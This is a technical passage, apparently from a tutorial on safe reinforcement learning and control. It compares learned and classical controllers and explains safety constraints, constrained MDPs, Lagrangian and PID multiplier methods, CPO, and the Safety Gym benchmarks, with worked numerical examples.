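Recht gives several reasons. If the state has d variables, each time step provides d equations for fitting a model but only one for fitting Q. Known error bounds also favour the model-based method, since the data it needs for a given accuracy grows roughly with d plus the number of inputs, while estimating the value function needs data that grows with d². Recht cautions that comparing such worst-case bounds is only suggestive. Policy gradient suffers from noise. Even when the task is only to set d inputs to zero, the size of its gradient estimate includes a term proportional to d^1.5, which grows 32-fold between 3 and 30 inputs. LSPI also needs a carefully chosen discount factor and a stabilising controller at every round, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that each controller will be stabilising.

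The test favours model-based methods because the true system and the fitted model were both exactly linear. Recht defends it by arguing that a complicated method that fails on a simple problem probably has a flaw. The results are also evidence against using models carelessly, since nominal control failed when it did not account for uncertainty in the fitted model.

Recht, Guy and Mania then tried random search on the standard simulated walking tasks, using linear policies instead of neural networks. It matched the best published results on all of them, though almost a quarter of 100 runs on the humanoid were slow to learn. Recht concluded that the tasks were easier than researchers had believed, and that success on them seemed to come more from exploiting the simulator's approximations than from learning reasonable ways of walking.

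### A comparison eight years later

Agyei and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer algorithms and the measurements that control engineers use. Their classical controller was a linear-quadratic regulator with integral action (LQI), which adds up past errors to remove a persistent offset. They gave DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2 the same quadratic cost to minimise.

The table shows the range across the four learned policies. Settling time is how long the output takes to come within 2% of its final value. The gain margin is how much stronger the controller's response could get before the system became unstable.

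| Benchmark | Settling time, LQI | Settling time, learned | Gain margin, LQI | Gain margin, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 7.7 s | 3.3–8.1 s | 40.0 dB | 1.8–2.5 dB |
| Two masses joined by a spring | 5.7 s | 7.7–10.7 s | 21.2 dB | 1.4–2.9 dB |
| Underwater vehicle | 6.6 s | 2.8–4.5 s | 25.3 dB | 13.3–16.5 dB |
| Real quadrotor, altitude | 3.6 s | 3.0–4.3 s | – | – |

The learned policies were often faster, but their gain margins were smaller in every simulated benchmark. In the two-mass benchmark, LQI tolerated an 11-fold increase in gain, while the learned policies tolerated increases of only 18 to 39%. The learned policies tolerated longer delays in that benchmark, 0.25 to 0.52 seconds compared with 0.17 seconds for LQI. Gain and delay margins both come from linear theory, so for a neural network they describe only small movements around an operating point.

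LQI failed in the harshest test. The researchers limited the underwater vehicle's rudder, commanded a large turn, and added actuator dynamics, a disturbance and noise. While the rudder was at its limit, LQI's sum of past errors kept growing, a problem known as windup, and the vehicle's oscillations grew without bound. All four learned policies overshot by 20 to 58% but then settled, although they had not been trained for these conditions.

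This is good evidence that learning can produce useful nonlinear behaviour from a quadratic cost, but weaker evidence against classical control, because engineers have standard remedies for windup and this LQI had none. Agyei and colleagues also used the same LQI weights for every benchmark, but took their main learning results from the best of five seeds, a kind of selection Henderson and colleagues had criticised. Agyei and colleagues conclude that the learned policies do not significantly outperform simple state feedback with integral action in standard regulation tasks. They acknowledge that they did not address safety, including violations of limits during exploration.

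### From risk-sensitive learning to safe learning

Some researchers had questioned optimising for the average outcome long before deep learning. In 1994 Matthias Heger proposed a form of Q-learning that judges each input by its worst possible outcome. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) set out the theory of optimising one expected total while keeping others within limits, and much of safe reinforcement learning now uses this formulation.

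Researchers then worked on safer exploration. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández started with behaviour that was robust but not very good and improved it cautiously, on tasks that included helicopter hovering. By 2015 there was enough research for them to publish *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which included methods that protect the system during learning, deployment or both. They divided the field into methods that add a safety factor to the objective and methods that guide exploration with outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

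From 2016, control theorists and machine-learning researchers met in regular sessions on learning-based control at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. Henderson and Recht published their critiques over the next two years. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) wrote that safe learning algorithms were still at an early stage, while safe control had a long history. They observed that most applications of reinforcement learning were simulations that ignored safety.

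Confidence in reward was also growing. In 2021 Silver and colleagues proposed the "Reward-is-Enough" hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022) quotes the hypothesis but lists safety and explainability among the obstacles to practical use. The two positions are compatible, because a reward that captures everything the designer wants may exist even if no designer can write it down.

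### Was it a shift?

To track how research interests changed, Schoellig and colleagues analysed all 182 papers from the conference sessions between 2016 and 2025. They used a language model to choose 25 key phrases from the papers, counted these phrases in titles and abstracts, and grouped related ones by hand. Neural networks and reinforcement learning recur alongside MPC, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions. They interpret the trend as control research adopting more flexible learning methods while keeping its emphasis on guarantees.

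That is nearly the opposite of a field giving up reward for safety. The count is inconclusive, however, because it groups "reinforcement learning" with "safe reinforcement learning". The sample is also selective, since the tutorial's lead authors organised the sessions, which were by invitation at a control conference. The research behind the successes in racing and walking continued throughout the same decade. The field as a whole therefore does not seem to have shifted from performance to safety. Safety research grew alongside performance research and often borrowed its algorithms.

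Model-free reinforcement learning still lacks built-in closed-loop guarantees, which Schoellig and colleagues list as "none intrinsic" in their overview of methods. Bradtke's convergence proof for linear-quadratic problems is a partial exception. Engineers can also add a guarantee from outside.

Researchers who rely on reward can answer many of the other complaints well. Thousands of simulated robots can crash during exploration without damage and gather a month of experience in minutes. Training is fast enough that researchers can repeat it with several seeds and keep the best policy. Domain randomisation prepares the policy for errors in the model. These answers require a good simulator, and Schoellig and colleagues add that the performance lost to randomisation is hard to predict. A randomised objective is also still an average, so a policy can score well but fail under a rare combination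 of conditions.

Simulation can help find such failures. If a policy completes three million independent runs without a crash, its crash rate in the simulator is below one in a million with 95% confidence. The real rate may be higher if the simulator leaves out a cause of crashes. The Abu Dhabi winner's simulator, for example, left out vision errors.

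## What does it mean for a controller to be safe?

One possible safety standard is a crash rate below one in a million. A stricter standard allows no violation in any run, and a looser one only keeps the average amount of violation below a set limit. A policy can meet one standard and fail another, so anyone who calls it safe needs to specify the standard.

All of these standards start from the machine's limits, which Schoellig and colleagues write as

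g(x, u) ≤ 0

The function g is positive whenever the state or the input is outside its limits. If a drone must stay below 120 metres, for example, g can be its altitude minus 120. A machine with several limits has several such functions.

### Why being within the limits is not enough

The scalar machine x′ = 1.2x + u has had no limits so far. Suppose now that its motor can push with a force of at most 0.5 in either direction, and that the machine breaks if the state goes beyond 4:

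|u| ≤ 0.5 and |x| ≤ 4

At x = 3 the machine is within its limits. The state tends to grow, so the best response is to brake fully, with u = −0.5 at every step. The state then moves to 3.10, 3.22, 3.36, 3.54, 3.74, 3.99 and 4.29, and exceeds the limit at the seventh step. No policy can prevent this, because the motor cannot push any harder.

Full braking takes a positive state x to 1.2x − 0.5, which is no larger than x only if x ≤ 2.5. From any state with |x| ≤ 2.5, the controller can therefore stay in that range at every later step. Outside that range, the distance beyond 2.5 grows by 20% per step even under full braking. A state between 2.5 and 4 satisfies the limit now but always leads to a violation later.

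A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed input keeps the next state in the set. A safe set is a control-invariant set within the limits, and the largest one for this machine is |x| ≤ 2.5.

Control invariance shows only that a safe policy exists. A set is forward invariant under a particular policy if that policy's inputs keep the state in the set. The short-sighted policy from the first section lets the state keep growing, so it eventually breaks the limit from every starting point except zero, even though a better policy could keep the machine safe from any point up to 2.5.

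A controller that plans ahead can still be unsafe if its plan is too short. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that follows another and checks only that they will not collide at the next step. At high speed, the car can pass this check and still be unable to brake in time. In the paper's simulated emergency-braking task, a model predictive controller that planned five steps ahead was braking as hard as it could by the fourth step, but a constraint violation was already unavoidable.

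The scalar machine behaves the same way. From x = 3, a six-step plan can satisfy the limit, but a seven-step plan cannot. From x = 2.51, the limit is not violated until step 28. Instead of planning further ahead, engineers often require each plan to end inside a known safe set, from which the controller can always keep satisfying the limit.

### Safety, stability and robustness

A resting point is stable if a machine that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the machine also converges to it. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) uses an oven to show how stability differs from safety. The oven is safe if it never exceeds 400 °F, and stable if it settles at the desired 200 °F. An oven that briefly reaches 420 °F before settling is stable but unsafe. One that never turns on is safe but never reaches 200 °F.

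The scalar machine can also have either property without the other. With u = −0.2x, the next state equals the present one, so a machine that starts within 2.5 of zero stays within its limits forever but never settles at zero. The optimal gain of 0.79, with the input capped at 0.5, makes zero asymptotically stable, but the machine still breaks its limit if it starts from x = 3. Instability can itself be dangerous, as in El Mabsout's example of a Segway-like robot that falls over and injures its rider.

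Robustness is the ability to keep either property despite disturbances and model errors. If the true factor is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the largest safe set shrinks from 2.5 to about 1.67. A machine at x = 2, which looked safe under the model, then breaks the limit after eight steps, even with full braking. The gain margins in the previous section measured only the robustness of stability, so a large margin does not show that a machine will stay within its limits.

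### Four standards of safety

The strictest standard is a hard constraint that holds for every disturbance the designer chooses to guard against:

g(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step, for every w in W

where W is the set of those disturbances. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 adds to the scalar machine's state, its largest safe set shrinks to |x| ≤ 2. If the disturbance can exceed about 0.42, no safe set remains. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, warn that worst-case standards can be too conservative, since a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage".

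A hard constraint can leave a planner without a solution, as with the drone-racing MPC. A soft constraint avoids this by allowing g(x, u) ≤ ε and penalizing the excess ε. Schoellig and colleagues note that, in convex problems, a large enough penalty proportional to ε gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever the hard constraint can be satisfied. The controller then exceeds the limit only when no solution stays within it.

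Some disturbances have no largest value. Gaussian noise, for example, can in principle be arbitrarily strong, so no policy can keep the scalar machine within its limits in every run. A chance constraint requires only a high probability of staying within them:

P[ g(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step from 0 to T ] ≥ 1 − δ

The run needs a fixed length T, because Gaussian noise will eventually push the scalar machine past its limit. The probability must also cover the whole run, because if each step has an independent 1% chance of a violation, 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one.

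The other two standards use a safety cost c(x, u), which might be 1 for each step outside the limits or the price of any damage. Let C be the total cost of one run. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of C over the worst runs, and a tail-risk constraint keeps it below a limit d:

CVaR(C) = min over z of { z + E[ max(C − z, 0) ] / (1 − α) } ≤ d

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses this definition and interprets it as the expected cost in the worst 1 − α share of runs, which is the worst 5% when α = 0.95.

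An expected-cost constraint averages over all runs:

E[ c(x₀, u₀) + γ c(x₁, u₁) + γ² c(x₂, u₂) + … ] ≤ d

Maximising expected reward under this constraint is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the formulation from Altman's 1999 book.

Two policies show how much the standards can differ. Policy A causes wear with a cost of 1 in every run. Policy B causes no damage in 99% of runs but crashes in the other 1%, with a cost of 100 per crash. Both have a mean cost of 1.

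| Standard | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at most 1 in every run | Passes | Fails |
| Cost at most 1 with 95% probability | Passes | Passes |
| Mean of the worst 5% of runs at most 1 | Passes (1) | Fails (20) |
| Expected cost at most 1 | Passes (1) | Passes (1) |

The expected-cost constraint does not distinguish between the two policies, so it allows the crashes that the first standard forbids. The cause is the same as for average reward, and *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls it "expectation myopia".

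Policy B also satisfies the chance constraint, but here the reason is that its crashes are rarer than the permitted 5%. It would fail a 99.5% requirement. If each crash cost 10,000 instead of 100, the policy would still satisfy the 95% requirement, which doesn't measure how far a cost exceeds the limit. The expected cost would rise to 100 and CVaR to 2,000. Majumdar and Pavone therefore consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but unsuitable when the size of the cost matters.

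Despite this weakness, expected cost has practical advantages. It has the same structure as expected reward, so a learner can estimate both in the same way (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Rare events are also hard to measure, because a thousand runs contain only ten from the worst 1% and the distribution of costs changes every time the learner updates the policy. With chance constraints, a small error in the model can also shift some runs across the cost threshold and so change whether a policy satisfies the constraint (*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, 2026).

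### Which standards imply which

CVaR is the strictest of the three probabilistic standards when all three use the same cost limit d and the chance constraint allows the same share of bad runs that CVaR averages over. If that share is 5%, the mean of the worst 5% of runs is never below the overall mean, so a bound on CVaR also bounds the expected cost. It also implies the chance constraint, because if more than 5% of runs cost more than d, the mean of the worst 5% is above d. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) warns that this implication may fail when the designer estimates CVaR from samples.

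Wachi and colleagues worked out the relations among seven other formulations, which do not include CVaR. One useful result turns a limit on a total into a limit on each step. Start with a budget b₀ = d and update it after every step:

b(next) = [ b − c(x, u) ] / γ

Since costs are never negative, the discounted total stays within d exactly when the cost of each step is at most the remaining budget. For example, with γ = 1 and a budget of 3, a run that has already accumulated a cost of 2 may add at most 1 more.

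Wachi and colleagues use this to show that requiring every run to stay within a total budget is a special case of a hard constraint at every step. The limit at each step depends on how much of the budget the run has already used, so a controller that enforces it has to track the remaining budget as an extra state variable. They apply the same idea to expected costs, but the resulting limits hold only on average.

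An expected-cost constraint can nevertheless guarantee a chance constraint if the designer chooses the cost and budget well. Let c be 1 at each step outside the limits and 0 otherwise, with no discount. Then

P[ at least one violation in the run ] ≤ E[ number of steps in violation ]

because a run with a violation has at least one such step. An expected count of at most 0.01 therefore guarantees that at least 99% of runs have no violation. A budget of 1 gives no such guarantee, since every run could have one violation. A budget of zero rules out violations altogether, except with probability zero, because no negative cost can offset them.

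A policy can meet the chance constraint and still exceed the same limit on the expected number of violations. Suppose that 1% of runs each spend 100 steps outside the limits and the rest stay within them. The chance of a violation is 1%, but the expected count is 1, so the policy meets a 1% chance constraint but exceeds a budget of 0.01. For this reason, Wachi and colleagues call the expected count a conservative approximation.

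Discounting weakens the guarantee because late violations count for less. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) quantified this effect in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.99 and a target of 1%, their formula guarantees a violation probability of at most 1.7% over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A smaller budget restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative. Mestres and colleagues still preferred a discount because it worked better in their experiments.

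### Safe during training or only afterwards

Any of these standards can apply only to the finished policy or also to every policy the machine runs during training. The broader requirement, called safe exploration, matters when training takes place on real equipment.

A controller that is safe after training may have been unsafe during it. In the braking task that Yang and colleagues studied, a policy trained for 50 steps eventually broke the safety limit, while one trained for 10,000 steps stayed within it. They report that the region of safe starting states typically starts small and expands as training proceeds.

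Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by interacting with the machine under a limit on expected total cost. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have one only after training has converged, and one has a guarantee both during training and after convergence. For hard limits at every step, nine of ten algorithms have guarantees for both phases, but those guarantees depend on assumptions about the machine. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that many algorithms enforce such limits through a separate mechanism, such as a safety filter.

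Offline reinforcement learning avoids risk during training because it learns from a fixed set of recorded data and never controls the machine. The finished policy can still be unsafe. Of the five offline algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list for expected total cost, three have no guarantee for the policy they produce.

A guarantee of "safety during learning" may not cover every run. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the phrase means that every policy the learner runs has an expected cost within the budget, so an individual run can still exceed the budget. The guarantee also holds only with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, so a 99% guarantee does not mean that 99% of runs are safe.

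Keeping every training run within a hard limit requires some knowledge of the system before the first trial. Without any information about the scalar machine's factor of 1.2, a learner cannot determine that x = 3 is already too far from zero. If the factor is known to lie between 1.1 and 1.3, the learner can keep the state within 1.67 of zero while it measures the factor, and then extend its range to 2.5.

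## Can a learner be trained to stay within a budget of violations?

Of the safety standards in the previous section, a limit on expected cost is the easiest to build into model-free training. The resulting problem, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected total reward, J_c(π) is the expected total safety cost and d is the budget. If engineers know the dynamics and there are few states and inputs, they can solve this exactly with linear programming, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain. Without a model, or with too many states, a learner has to approach the solution by trial and error.

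### A price on violations

Most algorithms turn the constraint into a price. They combine reward and cost in the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [ J_c(π) − d ]

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The algorithm adjusts λ during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the budget and lowering it when there is room to spare.

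In an earlier example, a cautious policy earns 100 per run, while a risky one earns 110 except in the 1% of runs where it crashes. The designer had to guess a crash penalty above 890 to make the cautious policy preferable. In a CMDP, the designer instead specifies an acceptable crash rate, and the algorithm looks for the penalty that achieves it.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, showed that the results of training can depend heavily on the size of a fixed penalty. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a safe region. With a penalty of 1, the robot committed a huge number of safety violations, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

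Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe a training loop that adds a second critic and a multiplier to an actor-critic method such as PPO. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the reward r and the safety cost c at every step.
2. Estimate J_c as the average total cost of the runs, and set λ = max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.
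3. Update the policy using the combined advantage (A − λA_c) / (1 + λ). The reward critic supplies the usual advantage A, and the cost critic supplies A_c, the same measure for cost.
4. Update both critics with the new data.

Suppose the budget is 25, λ is 0.5, η is 0.01 and the runs have an average cost of 60. The update raises λ to 0.5 + 0.01 × 35 = 0.85. Before the update, an input with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3 had a combined advantage of (2 − 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 0.33, so the learner would have made it more likely. With the new λ, the combined advantage is (2 − 0.85 × 3) / 1.85 = −0.30, so the learner makes it less likely. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy updates from growing with λ. Some earlier algorithms trained a single critic on the combined reward, but such a critic becomes out of date whenever λ changes.

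### When a price is as good as a constraint

For any λ, the highest value of L is at least as large as the highest reward within the budget, because a policy within the budget has J_c − d ≤ 0 and the λ term therefore cannot lower L below that policy's reward. The dual problem is to choose the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. Even the lowest bound may exceed the best reward within the budget, and the difference is the duality gap.

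Suppose that the designer in the crash example accepts crashes in up to 0.5% of runs, and that a crashed run earns no reward, so the risky policy averages 108.9. The bound is lowest at λ = 890, where both policies give L = 104.45. If the learner must use the same policy in every run, only the cautious one is within the budget, so the best average reward is 100, which leaves a gap of 4.45 below the bound. If it instead tosses a coin before each run to choose between the policies, it crashes in 0.5% of runs and earns 104.45 on average, which closes the gap.

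Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that randomised policies close the gap in general. Let ρ(x, u) be the discounted share of time that the machine spends in state x with input u. Then

J(π) = Σ ρ(x, u) r(x, u) / (1 − γ)

and J_c has the same form with c in place of r. Both are linear in ρ, and for any two policies there is a third whose ρ is any chosen weighted average of theirs. The learner can therefore reach every compromise between two policies, as the coin toss did. The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy stays within the budget with room to spare. Mathematicians call the second assumption Slater's condition.

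The theorem covers all possible policies, while a learner can use only those that its neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues show that this restriction costs little if the network is flexible enough. If it can match any policy's input probabilities to within ε, and rewards and costs are at most 1 in size, the loss is at most

(1 + λ*) ε / (1 − γ)

where λ* is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and λ* = 2, the loss is at most 3, when the largest possible total reward is 100. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in practice are less flexible, because they output only the mean and sometimes the variance of a distribution. Such a network cannot reproduce the coin toss if the two policies use very different inputs.

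Their convergence proof also assumes that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy for every penalty on violations. They tested this in a small grid world, where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each penalty, and shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step instead.

Uncertain dynamics can reopen the gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the learner knows a transition probability only to within a range and must plan for the worst case. The gap in this example is positive, and it returns to zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

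### Why violations oscillate

A zero duality gap means that a suitable penalty λ exists, but policies can exceed the budget while the algorithm is still adjusting λ. In the crash example, let λ start at zero with η = 1,000. The risky policy exceeds the permitted crash rate by 0.005, so λ rises by 5 per round and takes 178 rounds to reach 890. Until then the learner chooses the risky policy. Afterwards it switches back and forth between the two policies, so its crash rate matches the permitted rate only on average over many rounds.

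Most learners change their policies gradually, which makes the swings longer. Suppose that a policy has a single parameter θ, such as a speed setting, and that J and J_c both equal θ. Gradient ascent on L changes θ at the rate 1 − λ, while λ changes at the rate η(θ − d). Together these give

θ″ = −η (θ − d)

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The cost swings around the limit for ever. When the cost peaks, λ is still rising, and it doesn't reach its own peak until the cost has fallen back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle later. By then the price is too high, so the cost keeps falling.

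Stooke and colleagues recognised this as integral control. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, much like the sum of past errors in the LQI controller that suffered from windup. They replaced it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering:

λ = max[ 0, K_P (J_c − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_c − previous J_c) ]

where I is the running sum of J_c − d, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero. The proportional term responds immediately to the current violation. In the spring example, it adds −K_P θ′ to the right-hand side of the equation, which acts as friction. The derivative term raises the price while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. The integral term is still necessary, because it removes any persistent violation.

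Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks described below. When a four-legged robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, the proportional term damped the oscillations at four different cost limits. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding the proportional term made performance less sensitive to K_I in all four environments tested. The settings still depend on units, since multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the best λ by ten. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient.

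A multiplier can also keep rising without settling. In a heat-pump study discussed in a later section, it rose until it reached its cap. A multiplier always keeps rising when no policy meets the budget, because J_c − d then stays positive.

### Checking the budget at every update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed, does not carry a multiplier from one round to the next. At each update, it looks for the new policy that solves

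maximise E[ A(x, u) ]

subject to J_c(old policy) + E[ A_c(x, u) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and KL(new policy, old policy) ≤ δ

where the states come from the old policy's runs and the inputs from the new policy. The second line predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's data. This prediction is reliable only if the two policies are similar, so the third line limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much their input probabilities differ. The policies that satisfy this limit form the trust region.

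For small steps, reward and cost are almost linear in the policy's parameters, which makes the problem easy to solve. Suppose there are two parameters and the trust region allows a step of length 1. Raising either parameter by 1 adds 1 to the reward, and raising the second by 1 also adds 1 to the cost.

- Without a constraint, the best step is (0.71, 0.71).
- If the policy is 0.2 below the budget, CPO takes the step (0.98, 0.20).
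- If the policy is 0.5 over the budget, CPO takes the step (0.87, −0.50), which still improves the reward a little.
- If the policy is 1.5 over the budget, no step in the trust region is long enough. CPO then takes the step (0, −1), which reduces the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward.

Achiam and colleagues proved that an update that solves the problem exactly exceeds the budget by at most

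√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. The bound applies to neural-network policies throughout training, but it can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. A stricter form of the update keeps every policy within the budget if the first one is, but its steps are too small to be practical.

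In experiments, CPO kept simulated robots' violations close to the limit for most of training, while the ordinary multiplier method often corrected too much or too little. In the circle task, the multiplier method roughly met the limit until the four-legged robot learned to run, at about round 350. Violations then rose faster than the multiplier could increase. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on CPO's trust-region step.

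### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

An ordinary policy chooses its input from the machine's state alone, so it behaves the same whether a run has used none of its budget or nearly all of it. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and updates it after every step with the rule from the previous section. The learner receives its normal reward while the remaining budget is at least zero and, once it falls below zero, a fixed penalty n at every step. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can work on this modified problem without a multiplier.

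The method aims to keep every run within the budget, not just the average. A limit on expected cost can allow a rare crash if the other runs are safe, but here the crash uses up its own run's budget and triggers the penalty. The policy can also become more careful as its budget shrinks. If the starting budget varies during training, one policy can learn to handle a range of budgets.

Sootla and colleagues proved that the modified problem satisfies a Bellman equation, and that its optimal values approach those of the strict problem as n grows. In practice n is finite, so a policy may still carry a small risk of exceeding the budget if the reward is high enough, and the designer again has to choose a penalty. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds the multiplier to the state instead of the remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues argue that the remaining budget indicates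 risk more intuitively.

### The Safety Gym comparison

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tasks for comparing these algorithms. Its 18 constrained environments combine three simulated robots (a point robot, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) with three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) at two levels of difficulty. The layout changes at random before every run. Each step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area, counts as one violation.

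In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set a cost limit of 25 for runs of 1,000 steps, so the robots could spend an average of 2.5% of their time in violation. They trained each algorithm three times in every environment. The table gives average results relative to PPO without constraints. Excess cost is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, while the cost rate covers all of training.

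| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

Ray and colleagues ranked every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it. By this rule, the two multiplier methods came first because they exceeded the limit by almost nothing, and CPO lost the lead it had held in 2017. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's poor result to approximation errors, which seem to matter more on these harder tasks. The ranking isn't conclusive, because they tuned all the algorithms by hand and left out a learned failure predictor that served as a safety margin in most of the 2017 experiments.

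Meeting the limit cut the multiplier methods' reward by between two-thirds and three-quarters. With Doggo, they kept about 5% of the reward at best, although the unconstrained algorithms learned to walk well. The PID multiplier improved on these results the following year.

### Acting before the limit

A multiplier that starts at zero stays there until the policy exceeds the budget. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, PCPO, that penalizes the policy earlier. The difference g = J_c − d is negative within the budget. PCPO subtracts the barrier term −log(−g)/τ from the objective, where τ is a constant. This has the same effect as a multiplier of 1/(τ|g|), which rises as the policy approaches the limit. With τ = 10, the multiplier is 0.1 at g = −1, 1 at g = −0.1 and 10 at g = −0.01, and PCPO holds it constant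 beyond that point. Because the multiplier depends on the current value of g instead of a sum of past violations, it doesn't build up a lag.

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on simulated walking robots with speed limits. They set each cost limit at half the constraint cost of an unconstrained policy and trained every algorithm six times. The table compares PCPO with two of the six other algorithms, TRPO with a multiplier and an earlier barrier method called IPO.

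| Robot and cost limit | TRPO with multiplier | IPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | reward 1,307, cost 259 | reward 1,096, cost 247 | reward 1,342, cost 239 |
| Walker, 333 | reward 2,785, cost 295 | reward 3,138, cost 344 | reward 3,572, cost 313 |
| Ant, 465 | reward 3,444, cost 467 | reward 3,966, cost 505 | reward 3,752, cost 449 |
| Half-cheetah, 450 | reward 3,303, cost 515 | reward 3,835, cost 476 | reward 3,747, cost 432 |

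PCPO met the limit on all four robots and earned more reward than any other method that did. Its results were also more consistent. On the half-cheetah, the 95% confidence interval for its cost was ±16, compared with ±294 for TRPO with a multiplier. However, the comparison did not include the PID multiplier, which was designed to damp the same oscillations. In addition, the barrier acts on the policy's average cost, so the robot can still break a limit in a particular run.

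### Good rounds that cancel bad ones

An average over training can hide violations too. If the cost is 5 over the budget in one round and 5 under it in the next, the sum of J_c − d is zero, although the policy exceeded the budget in half of the rounds. The ordinary multiplier responds to this sum, so room to spare in earlier rounds can delay its response to a violation. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, measure violation as

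Σ max(0, J_c − d)

where the sum runs over rounds and good rounds count as zero. Stooke and colleagues had used a similar measure to compare their multipliers. Pandit and colleagues treat regret in the same way. Regret is the amount by which a policy performs worse than the best policy within the budget. A policy can beat that benchmark only by exceeding the budget, so their measure gives it no credit for doing so.

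This problem is simpler than full reinforcement learning. Before each run, the learner observes the operating conditions and selects one of several ready-made controllers to use for the whole run. It estimates each controller's performance and violations from earlier runs, and recalculates the penalty for violations every time. The penalty is zero if the estimated violations are within the budget. Otherwise, it is just high enough to bring them back to the budget, up to a cap.

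Pandit and colleagues tested this method on a simulated quadrotor, with six controllers and a 1.75 cm budget for average overshoot, and on a simulated building, with eight thermostat schedules and a daily discomfort budget. Total violation was 6 to 9 times lower than with an ordinary multiplier or a related method that keeps a queue of past violations. On the quadrotor, regret was 57, compared with 94 for the multiplier and 88 for the queue. The new method settled within 1,000 runs, while the two older ones took about 10,000.

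The method caps the penalty weight on violations, and this cap must be higher than the best weight. When Pandit and colleagues set the cap too low, discomfort in the building stayed at almost three times the budget. The main version averages each round's violation over all operating conditions, so a policy can exceed the budget in some of them. A second version limits total violation without this averaging, but it requires a choice that is safe in all conditions, such as a known fallback controller. The researchers leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work.

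### The cost of learning a limit by breaking it

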